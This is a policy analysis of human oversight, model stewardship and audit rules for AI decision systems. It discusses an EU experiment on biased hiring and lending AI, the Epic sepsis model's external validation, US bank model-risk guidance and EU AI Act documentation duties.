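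2. The researchers trained models on these results to predict who would do well. The "generic" version used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.
3. Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair one and a third the generic one. The screen showed the AI's grade for each characteristic and an overall grade.
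4. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

The researchers told the professionals whether they had the fair or the generic AI, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Even when the AI's recommendation was strongest, the professionals followed it only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The fair AI had no more influence than the generic one.

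The Commission's short account of the study is easy to misread on this point. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that overseers were just as likely to follow either kind of AI but leaves out how rarely they followed it, so a reader could take the finding for automation bias. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion instead. It cost them money:

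| Average result | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid to bankers | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Points repaid if they had followed the AI | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Sums solved by recruiters' choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved if they had followed the AI | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance. But the advantage of following the AI is probably overstated, because the applicants came from the same group that the researchers had used for training, with no separate test set.

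Without AI, recruiters favoured women over men, while bankers treated them alike. With the fair AI, the overall preference for women disappeared. According to the conference paper and the full report's summary, the generic AI turned that preference into a bias against women. The report's detailed results are milder, showing that both AIs reduced the bias against men, that the generic AI's grades for gender had only a marginal effect, and that the preference clearly reversed among male professionals. If a biased AI produced more balanced choices, this was because opposite biases partly cancelled out, which would not happen in a firm where the staff and the model are biased towards the same group.

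The generic AI made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI ignored nationality, but German professionals who used it remained as biased against Italians as before. The report is inconsistent about whether the generic AI influenced Germans or Italians more. It is clearer that personal preferences affected choices about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. Using the fair AI therefore did not make professionals fair, but it also didn't help them discriminate more precisely, which some researchers had feared.

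The professionals had little insight into this. They rated the two AIs as equally fair, even though the researchers had told them which one they were using. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than the others. An organisation may therefore learn very little by surveying its overseers to find out whether they are too trusting.

The experiment's task, choosing between strangers for a few euros, is quite different from a loan officer's work. The professionals got no feedback, saw no totals and did not have to justify a disagreement. The experiment tests the first form of oversight, case-by-case review, under conditions that gave people little help.

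### Automation bias and explanations

Other studies have found too much trust. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the research on reliance as contradictory, with some studies finding that people ignore AI advice and others that they follow it blindly. Some of the work they cite suggests that people follow advice selectively, when it agrees with what they already believe, which could explain both findings. This pattern is especially bad for catching bias, because overseers accept output that matches their own prejudices and doubt output that is fairer than their own judgment.

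Human oversight can also fail when people have too much to review. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, cites a report by the news outlet 404 Media on contractors hired to grade the answers of OpenAI's models. Several lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the causes of automation bias include tiredness, workload, complex tasks, poor training, screen design, and whether people are accountable for the result. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, and the deployer controls most of the rest. Yet item (b) of Article 14, on awareness, addresses providers, who could read it as a duty to print a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should instead require measures that work, and that Article 26(2) gives deployers a share of the duty. They also see a risk of overcorrection.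 Since the Act mentions only excessive trust, a provider has a reason to design its system so that overseers override it too often. The extra errors then harm the deployer and the people those decisions affect.

Explanations could help an overseer if they pointed her to something she can check, such as the missed payment. They could also make a wrong output more persuasive, and Corrêa and colleagues list excessive reliance among the side effects of explainability. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, everyone with an AI saw a grade for each characteristic. The generic AI's screen showed that it marked applicants down for being Italian, yet the AI still moved choices towards Germans, so disclosure was not enough to stop the discrimination. But no group received the AI's advice without the grades, so the experiment can't show whether the grades helped or hurt.

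A study of explanations should report both how often overseers correct the model's errors and how often they wrongly override its correct outputs. Suppose an explanation lowers the correction rate from 40% to 10% and the wrongful override rate from 10% to 5%. The professionals would agree with the model more often and might say they trust it more, but the ratio of corrections to wrongful overrides, measured by these rates, would fall from 4 to 2. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases, total errors per 1,000 cases would still fall from 125 to about 93, because the professionals would interfere less. That is still well above the 50 errors the model would make alone.

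Automation bias is also hard to prove afterwards. An officer who confirmed a wrong refusal may have had her own reasons for it, so Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a single decision will rarely be enough to prove bias. They suggest that experts examine the working conditions and the time stamps. According to the log, the officer took two minutes over the applicant with the 27% probability of default, but that alone does not prove automation bias. Five hundred refusals in a row, each confirmed within two minutes and without a comment, would be strong evidence that nobody was checking.

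### Green's argument

In a 2022 review, the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. According to the summary in Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), such policies often assume people can do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably, and may give false reassurance about flawed or controversial systems. In this argument, the rule itself causes the harm. Officials who might have rejected a doubtful system accept it because a person will check the results. If that person can't catch the errors, the public is worse off than if there had been no rule and the officials had rejected the system. When something goes wrong, the officer who confirmed the result is also the easiest person to blame.

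The Joint Research Centre's results support the premise about what people can do, at least for decisions made one at a time. The claim about what officials would otherwise have rejected is harder to test. Amsterdam is a partial counterexample. Investigators would have looked into every application that Smart Check flagged, but the city did not treat this as a sufficient safeguard. It measured the results and stopped the project.

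One reply is that overseers do more than correct errors. Crick cites work by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, who distinguish several roles for the human, including justifying decisions, bearing responsibility and slowing a process down. Corrêa and colleagues add empathy. In their example, a teacher learns that a failing student has been caring for siblings and gives the student more time. If the exam mark were the only standard, the benefit condition would count this as a wrongful override. This is a fair objection to relying only on the arithmetic. But a teacher with 300 students and no power to extend a deadline can't usefully show empathy, and an overseer who has responsibility without authority is only exposed to blame. These roles therefore depend on the same working conditions as error correction.

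### Testing overseers with planted errors

Langer and colleagues contrast two ways to check whether oversight meets legal requirements. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and that a stop button exists. This takes little effort, but the overseer whose reviews raised the number of errors from 50 to 125 could pass. The second is to give overseers outputs that include known errors and measure how many they catch. This takes time and expertise, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, running an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt.

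Suppose the lender slips 250 test applications into an officer's normal work, 50 with planted errors and 200 with outputs known to be right. She corrects 20 of the 50 and overturns 20 of the 200. Her true correction rate is probably between 26% and 54%, and her wrongful-override rate between 6% and 14%. Even if we take the highest correction rate and the lowest wrongful-override rate, the ratio between them is only about 9. It should be above 19 for a model that is wrong in 5% of cases, so this fairly small test is enough to show that she shouldn't review every case.

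Planting errors also avoids the long wait for loan outcomes, because the tester created the fault, for example by entering months instead of years, and already knows the right answer. But the test covers only the kinds of fault someone thought to plant. In this test one output in five is wrong, compared with one in twenty in ordinary work, and an officer who keeps finding errors may check more carefully than usual. The lender also has to remove the planted cases before any letter goes out. To test for prejudice, it could give different officers the same application with different applicant names and compare the results.

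It isn't clear how often to repeat such tests. Langer and colleagues mention system updates and staff changes as possible reasons to repeat them. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous assessment because oversight could make things worse for the people concerned if nobody checks its effects.

### Time, authority and the quality of overrides

In September, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Crick, who advises the UK government on science but wrote in a personal capacity, quotes the committee's statement on automated decisions that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants the reviewer to have enough information and independence to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick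 adds that the reviewer needs permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government's deadline for replying has passed, and it has so far made no commitments in response.

Time is the easiest of these conditions to calculate. Reviewing 1,000 applications for two minutes each takes about 33 hours. Reviewing only the 100 least certain ones for 15 minutes each takes 25 hours and gives the reviewer time to phone an employer or read a payslip carefully.

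Authority is harder to provide, because it depends on how an organisation treats people who disagree. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals after the experiment. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

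A lender can provide some of that feedback from its own records. Suppose officers approve 200 applicants whom the model would have refused, and 30 of them default. If the lender gains 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, the overrides earned 170 − 120 = 50 units, so the officers probably knew something that the model did not. If 50 had defaulted, the overrides would have lost 50 units. The lender can't check this way when officers refuse applicants whom the model would have approved, because there is no loan to track.

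The lender should also compare overrides between groups. Officers may approve good applicants of one nationality whom the AI rejected and overlook equally good ones of another, and the overrides could still be profitable. The experiment suggests this is a danger, because the professionals' own preferences persisted when the AI's advice was fair. Asking officers to record a reason for each override would make such a pattern easier to investigate.

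### Moving oversight to the institution

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that organisations should stop relying on individual reviewers and build a system of oversight around them, with rules for overriding the AI, feedback for staff, and monitoring of the decisions that people and AI make together. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) makes a related sociological argument that the quality of oversight depends less on one person's relationship with a machine than on relationships among the people who shape the system or live with its results.

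Some financial regulators have similar doubts about relying on an individual reviewer. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, considered overall accountability more important than individual review. A lender's managers would then answer for the refusal rate, the gaps between groups and the losses, whether or not an officer approved each decision. Bank examiners' guidance on human control is part of the wider governance of models.

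Institutional oversight can detect a gap between two districts that no single reviewer can. It also gives the people who chose the model a reason to care about its errors. But managers who evaluate their own totals, like internal auditors, can choose flattering measures, so someone outside the organisation has to be able to check them.

Totals also can't show that one missed payment belongs to somebody else with the same name. The loan officer may not be able to tell either, since the credit report looks normal, but the applicant would know at once. Crick argues that notice, reasons, challenge and redress belong in the same system as technical monitoring. A refusal letter that names the missed payment, and a member of staff with the time and power to correct it, would probably do more to fix this kind of error than a second officer reading the same file.

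## From data stewardship to governance of the whole lifecycle

When a lender's staff remove someone else's missed payment from an applicant's file, the correction doesn't change a model already trained on that file, because the error has already influenced the model's weights. This hardly matters for one wrong record among 50,000, but it does when the same mistake appears in thousands of them. Rules for the care of records offer little help with a model that has already learned from those records.

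### Data stewardship in US health care

In April 2006 the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) brought 36 people together to discuss the secondary use of health records, meaning any use outside a patient's direct care, such as research, quality measurement or marketing. The resulting white paper, *Toward a National Framework for the Secondary Use of Health Data* (Safran, Bloomrosen and colleagues, 2007), called for openness about such uses and for the debate to focus on who controls access to the data instead of who owns them.

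Later that year the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (NCVHS), which advises the US health department, turned these ideas into a list of attributes in *Enhanced Protections for Uses of Health Data* (2007): accountability and a chain of trust, transparency, individual participation, de-identification, security, data quality, and oversight. AMIA developed the principles further in 2008. In this tradition, data stewardship is the responsibility of everyone who collects, stores, shares or otherwise uses personal health information, including anyone who later receives it.

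Data stewardship depends most on the chain of trust. A hospital gives records to a contractor, which may pass them to its own agents, and each contract along the way should impose the same limits as the first. NCVHS heard that this often failed in practice. Many contracts were vague about what the contractor could do, nobody had to review them periodically, and contractors did not have to tell the hospital who their agents were. In one of its examples, a records vendor pays another company to host a hospital's data. Without the hospital ever finding out, the hosting company removes the identifying details and sells the data to a supplier of health products, which uses them to target marketing at particular areas.

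De-identified data were the largest gap. US privacy law let holders use them for any purpose, and the AMIA panel had excluded from its scope data that truly could not be traced back to a person. NCVHS wanted contracts to specify who could receive such data and for what purpose. The gap matters more now because developers can train models on de-identified records, and the protections may no longer apply by the time training starts.

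### The trained model as a lasting artefact

*From Data Stewardship to Model Stewardship* (Rozenblit, Labkoff and Safran, 2026), which shares two authors with the white paper, argues that data stewardship is not enough because training a model differs in kind from the uses the earlier frameworks considered. A conventional study analyses records to produce a finding limited by its methods and sample, whereas training produces an artefact that a company can sell worldwide and hospitals can run on new patients for years. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) similarly argues that data governance in general developed around stable records, each with an owner and a location.

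The argument centres on decontextualisation, the loss of the setting in which people recorded the data. Health records reflect a hospital's workflows, coding habits, billing incentives and shortages as well as its patients' illnesses. Rozenblit and colleagues distinguish this from poor data quality, which better documentation can improve. A model trained at an academic medical centre that aggressively treats sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs) learns different signals from one trained at a community hospital, even if both sets of records are accurate. For example, if doctors at the first hospital order a certain blood test for almost every feverish patient, while doctors at the second order it only when they already suspect sepsis, the presence of a test result is a much stronger sign of sepsis at the second hospital, and cleaning the data would not remove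 that difference.

This contrast with older uses of data is slightly overstated, because doctors had for decades applied published risk formulas to patients in different places from those the formulas were fitted to. But journals described the original patients and printed the formula's weights for any doctor to read. A commercial model can arrive in a software update without a description of its training patients or weights that doctors can read.

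Rozenblit and colleagues propose four minimum duties. Developers should document where the training data came from, so that users know which populations and practice settings the model reflects. The model should be validated across institutions before it is used outside its training context. Monitoring should continue as clinical practice changes, and accountability should follow the model through its life instead of staying with the data.

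### Trained on five health systems, used in fifty

Rozenblit and colleagues also ask who should count as the steward when five health systems supply the training data and fifty use the resulting model, but leave the question open. The steward could be the suppliers, the users or the developer. The suppliers know how their staff recorded the data but may never learn where the model is used. The users can see how the model performs on their patients and can switch it off, but they don't have the training data to inspect. Only the developer deals with all of these health systems and can change the model's weights.

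A single steward can't perform all four duties, so it makes more sense to divide them:

| Duty | Who is able to perform it |
|---|---|
| Document the training data | The developer, using an account from each of the five of how it records and codes illness |
| Validate before use elsewhere | Each of the fifty, on its own patients, with the developer's help |
| Monitor for changes in context | Each of the fifty measures, and the developer combines the results |
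| Answer for the model | The developer for each version, and each health system for how it uses that version |

The third row is easy to neglect. Suppose a flaw in the model harms two patients a year in each of the fifty health systems. A local safety committee would probably put its two cases down to bad luck. Only someone who receives reports from all fifty systems could notice the 100 cases. In the EU, the AI Act's post-market monitoring rules give the provider of a high-risk system a similar job. For any other model, the contracts would have to require this reporting, and a developer has little reason to ask for it if it expects the reports to reveal problems.

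### Whether product law and contracts already cover it

One objection is that none of this requires a new kind of stewardship, because manufacturers are already liable for defective products wherever people use them, and buyers and sellers can settle the rest by contract.

Product law covers part of the problem, especially for medical devices that an outside body assesses before sale. But that assessment concerns the product's stated purpose, so a product can pass and still work badly in one of the fifty health systems because staff there order tests differently. Liability applies after the harm, and a patient would have to prove that an alert that never came would have changed the outcome. Product law covers less outside medicine, because product liability mainly compensates for injury and damaged property and offers nothing to a loan applicant whom a model wrongly refused.

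The evidence on contracts supports both sides. In 2007, NCVHS found that the contracts meant to maintain the chain of trust were vague and rarely checked. Yet it mainly recommended better contracts, with explicit limits on use, equivalent terms for every agent, and regular confirmation that contractors complied. A good contract could impose all four duties on a developer. But a small hospital is unlikely to get one from a large vendor unless a regulator or purchasing group writes the terms, and patients aren't parties to it. The objection is therefore right about using contracts, but someone still has to decide what they require.

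### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large US vendor of health records software, released a model in 2018 that scored patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The best-known independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

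Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but at Michigan it was 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. Patients had sepsis in 843 of those stays, about one in eight, and the model missed the other 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 183 of the 2,552 were both flagged by the model and not given antibiotics in time.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, attributes the discrepancy to how Epic defined sepsis, rather than to a model that worked where it was developed and failed elsewhere. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The model was therefore trained to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised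 it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and discarded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the definition behind it was of little use to a hospital.

This still supports the argument about decontextualisation, though less directly. Billing codes and the timing of treatment reflect institutional habits that a model can learn to use as signs of illness. But because the comparison changed both the hospital and the definition, it can't show how much of the drop came from the change of hospital.

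Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner test in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They ran the original model at four US health systems under a single definition, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an even wider range, from 0.47 to 0.83, in other external tests. The four systems differ in their patients as well as their practices, so decontextualisation doesn't explain all of the variation. For a hospital deciding whether to trust the model, the cause matters less than how poorly the vendor's figure predicted performance at other sites.

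Much has changed since 2021. Epic released a second version in 2022, built from boosted trees, which each site can tune on its own past patients. The 2026 study tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. It beat the original on every measure at all four systems, though results still varied:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, among those scored | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
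| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score above which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The third row matters most in practice. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and nothing on the screen would have revealed the mistake. The researchers therefore recommend that every hospital validate the model locally, which is also the second of the four duties.

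All four sites in the study had tuned the model, so the results do not show how it performs untuned. The alerts could also have made the model look more accurate than it was, because a doctor who sees one may order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the definition of sepsis. This bias was probably small, because the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch. The study was not designed to test whether the new version saves lives.

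Two details suggest that stewardship has improved less than the model. The researchers cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as the source for Epic's own results on the new version, an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Controls, records and owners at each stage

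The four duties become practical only when each stage of a model's life has a check, a document that proves the check took place, and a person who answers for it. For the loan model, the arrangement might look like this:

| Stage | Control | Record | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Check the data's origin, permitted uses and definitions | Datasheet | The provider's data manager |
| Training | Make the build repeatable | Lineage file | The development team |
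| Validation | Tests by people who did not build the model | Report with known limits | Independent validator |
| Release | Approval against criteria fixed beforehand | Signed approval of one version, use and threshold | A named manager in the lending business |
| Monitoring | Limits that trigger a response | Monitoring results and incidents | Deployer, who reports to the provider |
| Change | Run old and new versions on the same cases | Change record | Whoever proposes the change, with a separate approver |
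| Retirement | Switch off, and find the systems that still use the scores | Archived model and closing note | The same named manager |

**A datasheet** answers standard questions about a dataset: why it was collected, whom it covers, who is missing, how staff labelled the cases, and which uses are ruled out. For the lender's 50,000 loans, it would record how late a payment had to be to count as missed, and that the data exclude applicants the lender refused. Someone who knows the loan book could write the datasheet in a day, but reconstructing it five years later, after that person has left, might be impossible.

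**Lineage** connects the data to one version of the model. The lineage file can hold hashes of the dataset and the code, the training settings, the random seed and the list of cases held back for testing. Amsterdam could not reproduce its split of the Smart Check data because it lacked the seed and the list of test cases.

Article 10 of the AI Act will make much of this compulsory for high-risk systems, starting with stand-alone ones in December 2027. The provider must manage its training, validation and testing data in a way that suits the system's purpose. This includes recording where the data came from, why they were first collected, how they were labelled and cleaned, and what the provider assumes they measure. It must also look for gaps and for biases likely to affect people's health, safety or rights. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete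 and free of errors.

Article 10(4) is the closest the Act comes to a rule on decontextualisation. As far as the system's intended purpose requires, the data must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use it. A provider that trained a sepsis model at academic centres and sold it to community hospitals would have to explain why that was acceptable. However, the article sets no test for whether the data are representative enough, and the provider writes the statement of purpose against which they are judged. A hospital is responsible for the data it enters, to the extent that it controls them, but Article 10 does not require it to check whether the training data resemble its patients.

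Documentation is also harder for a system built on a foundation model, a large model that one company trains for general use and others adapt. In *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) point out that using such a model shifts some of the uncertainty to the original training data and the method of adaptation. A hospital software company can write a good datasheet for the 20,000 notes it used to tune the model and still know very little about what the model learned before tuning.

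**Release approval** should specify a version, a use and a threshold. If the lender approves only "the credit model", staff can later use it to set interest rates or raise the threshold without anyone approving the change. The person who signs should belong to the business unit that profits from the model, so that the gains and losses fall on the same budget. The validator should work outside that unit.

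**Change control** should compare individual decisions as well as averages. Suppose the lender retrains its model and runs both versions on the last 10,000 applications. Each refuses 2,500, and they are equally accurate. But 300 applicants would change from approved to refused, and 300 others from refused to approved. If 120 of the newly refused (40%) are self-employed, compared with 6% of all applicants, the new version treats that group very differently, and neither the refusal rate nor the accuracy would show it. The lender should have someone review the 600 changed decisions before release, and keep the old version ready in case it has to go back.

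Local tuning makes it harder to establish who owns a change. Each organisation that tunes the new Epic model has its own weights, so there may be dozens of models to look after under one name. Under the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system in a way the provider's assessment did not foresee takes on the provider's duties. A hospital should therefore find out whether the vendor's assessment covered local tuning before tuning the model.

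**Retirement** tends to get the least attention. Before the lender switches the model off, it has to find every other program that uses the score, perhaps one that sets credit limits. It should archive the weights and the decision log for as long as people can contest the decisions. The AI Act requires providers to keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years from when the system goes on the market, so a model used for twelve years could outlast that duty. A vendor can also release a successor without anyone retiring the original, as happened with the old Epic model. Each of those 100 or so organisations would need someone whose job includes asking why the original is still running.

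### When the training data must be deleted

European data protection law lets people demand the deletion of their personal data in some circumstances. If a former borrower does so, the lender can delete her records from its database, but its model has already learned from her loan.

For the three-feature formula this is nearly harmless. No one can learn anything about one borrower from four numbers fitted to 50,000 loans, and retraining without her data takes seconds and barely changes the weights. But a large language model can memorise passages from its training text and repeat them, and retraining it from scratch may cost millions. The legal answer depends largely on this difference, because it is hard to regard a model as free of personal data if someone could extract a person's data from it.

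Developers can prepare for deletion by splitting the data. If they train 20 separate models, each on a twentieth of the records, and combine their predictions, removing one person means retraining one model out of 20. The benefit shrinks as requests accumulate. Twenty requests from random people would affect about 13 of the 20 models. The combined prediction may also be less accurate, because each model has learned from fewer records. Other methods adjust the finished weights to approximate what training without the data would have produced, but it is difficult to prove that this has removed all of the data's influence.

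Sometimes a company has to delete an entire model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition models it had built with its users' photos. A company without lineage records couldn't reliably comply with such an order, because it would not know which of its models were trained on the photos.

Deletion can also conflict with auditability. If the lender retrains without the borrower's record and destroys the old version, nobody can rerun the decisions that version made about other people. One compromise is to stop using the old version but keep a sealed copy until the period for complaints ends. This is easy to defend when the model is a formula with four numbers, but the former borrower has a stronger case for destroying a model that can reproduce personal data. Destroying it would leave the applicants who were refused without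 their evidence.

### Model risk management in banking

Banks have practised this kind of governance longer than most industries. In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They treated models as a source of risk from development to use, and asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, validate them and review each one at least once a year.

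On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps most of the earlier structure but gives banks more freedom to adapt it. It sets no review interval, so how often a model is validated depends on its purpose, its method and how often it changes. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

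Its most useful idea, carried over from 2011, is effective challenge, which means critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life. Those experts need the competence to find faults, enough independence to report them, and the standing to get them fixed. A junior analyst might find that the loan model fails for self-employed applicants and report this to the head of the team that built it. That analyst probably has the competence but lacks the independence and standing.

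The inventory covers models in use and under development, with enough information to understand their individual and combined risks. The combined view can reveal problems that separate reviews miss. If a bank's credit, pricing and collections models all use the same income figure from one document reader, an error in that reader affects all three, but each model's validator might reasonably regard the figure as someone else's responsibility.

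For vendor models, the agencies accept that a bank may never see the code, the data or the method. They still advise the bank to learn how the model works and what data the vendor used, and to compare the model's outputs with real results. A hospital that followed this advice for its sepsis software would have checked the software as the Michigan researchers did, perhaps in the first year. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without validating them internally.

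The definitions leave some gaps. SR 26-2 defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theory, and excludes simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet. Adding up a point scorecard is simple arithmetic, but a statistical method chose the points, so a bank could argue either way. More importantly, the guidance defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences. Suppose a bank makes 20,000 loans, earns 1 unit on each one repaid and loses 4 on each default. If 10% default, its profit is 10,000 units. A fault that wrongly refuses 200 good applicants a year costs the bank 200 units, or 2% of its profit. The bank could classify the fault as immaterial, even though 200 people went without a loan. Fair lending law may protect some of them, but a bank that ranks its models only by financial risk will look for such faults last.

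SR 26-2 is also explicitly non-binding, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies say they drew on fifteen years of supervisory experience, but the guidance contains no figures on losses avoided or faulty models caught. Banking has the most developed procedures, but there is no public proof of how well they work.

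### The examiners' framework for generative and agentic AI

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes from the guidance generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as sending a payment. The agencies describe both as novel and rapidly evolving, and leave each bank to choose suitable controls under its general risk management. The guidance may cover the lender's default formula, but it does not cover the language model that summarises applicants' documents.

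In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for such systems in *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54. Following an executive order published that October, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that the law had called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore includes ordinary customer service chatbots, although in other debates it refers to machines that surpass human intelligence.

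The framework has sixteen components, from permitted use to internal audit. Its main principle is that controls should depend on what could go wrong, not on how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By the same reasoning, the lender should worry more about a basic program that sends refusal letters than about a powerful model that suggests wording for them.

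Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a framework that covers systems from design to retirement. A bank may keep a complete inventory, require approval at important points in a system's life, and consider compliance throughout. Data governance extends to what the system creates, such as prompts, outputs and logs. Validation may have to allow for outputs that vary between runs and for vendors that update their models continuously.

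The repeated "may" is deliberate. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the document and that it creates no new requirements. A bank would still be unwise to ignore it, since Morrison Foerster notes that it gives insight into what examiners may consider. But if an examiner finds that a bank has no record of when its vendor changed the model behind the loan summaries, the examiner can't cite the framework as a rule the bank has broken. The examiner would have to connect the missing record to an existing legal duty or an unsafe practice, which is much easier after something has gone wrong.

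## Ways to require audits and explanations by law

The OCC's examiners can't penalise a bank for ignoring a framework that creates no duties. Lawmakers who want binding rules have four main options: require documents about a model or an audit against a metric, give affected people a right to reasons, or limit which models may be used to decide a case. An organisation can formally comply with any of these requirements without changing anything for the people its model is used to judge.

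| Requirement | What it binds | Who can check it | How to meet it on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The provider's files | The provider itself, an outside assessor or a regulator | Describe procedures that nobody follows |
| Audit against a metric | A number calculated from results | The auditor, and readers of the published summary | Pick favourable data, or decide that the tool is out of scope |
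| Reasons for the affected person | The account of one decision | That person, then an authority or court | Send a stock phrase |
| Limit on the type of model | The model's structure | Anyone who has the model | Feed a readable formula with scores from an opaque model |

The EU AI Act relies mainly on documentation, while New York City's hiring law relies mainly on audits. EU data protection law and US credit law give people a right to reasons for decisions about them. Legal limits on which types of model can be used are mostly still proposals.

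### Documents and self-assessment under the AI Act

Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. An annex lists the contents, including the system's purpose and general logic, the main design choices, the origin of the data, the test results, and the expected accuracy for particular groups. The loan model's file would include, for example, the provider's reasons for choosing those three features and for counting a payment three weeks late as missed. Regulators can demand to see the file, but applicants can't.

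Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider's instructions to the deployer must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks, oversight and logs. They must also describe the system's ability to help explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider can therefore probably sell a neural network that gives no reasons for its scores, as long as the loan officer learns what a score of 27% means. Neither article expressly requires an interpretable model or an explanation for the applicant.

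In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) object that the law doesn't clearly distinguish transparency, explainability and interpretability, and that it specifies no measure of fairness. They fear that companies will invest less if their liability is unclear. They cite the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the final text doesn't specify a fairness measure either. No single measure suits every use, which is a reason not to specify one, but the omission lets the provider choose the measure by which others will judge its system.

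Article 43 determines who checks all this before sale. For most of the uses on the Act's list, including credit scoring, hiring and access to benefits, the provider assesses itself:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the system complies.
3. It verifies that the design process and the monitoring plan match the documentation.

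The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, without needing an outside assessment first. However, biometric systems need an outside assessor unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards, and AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that product law already requires. Software used to decide loan applications can therefore reach the market with less outside scrutiny than software used to analyse medical scans.

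Self-assessment is practical because there are few qualified assessors, and waiting for one could delay a small company's product by months. A provider with a false file also takes some risk, since regulators can inspect the file later and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking its duties. The documentation may be most valuable as evidence. If the lender's file from 2027 shows that the model did badly on self-employed applicants, the lender can't claim in 2029 that nobody knew. But the file is useful as evidence only if somebody reads it, and a regulator with a small staff will probably read it only after complaints.

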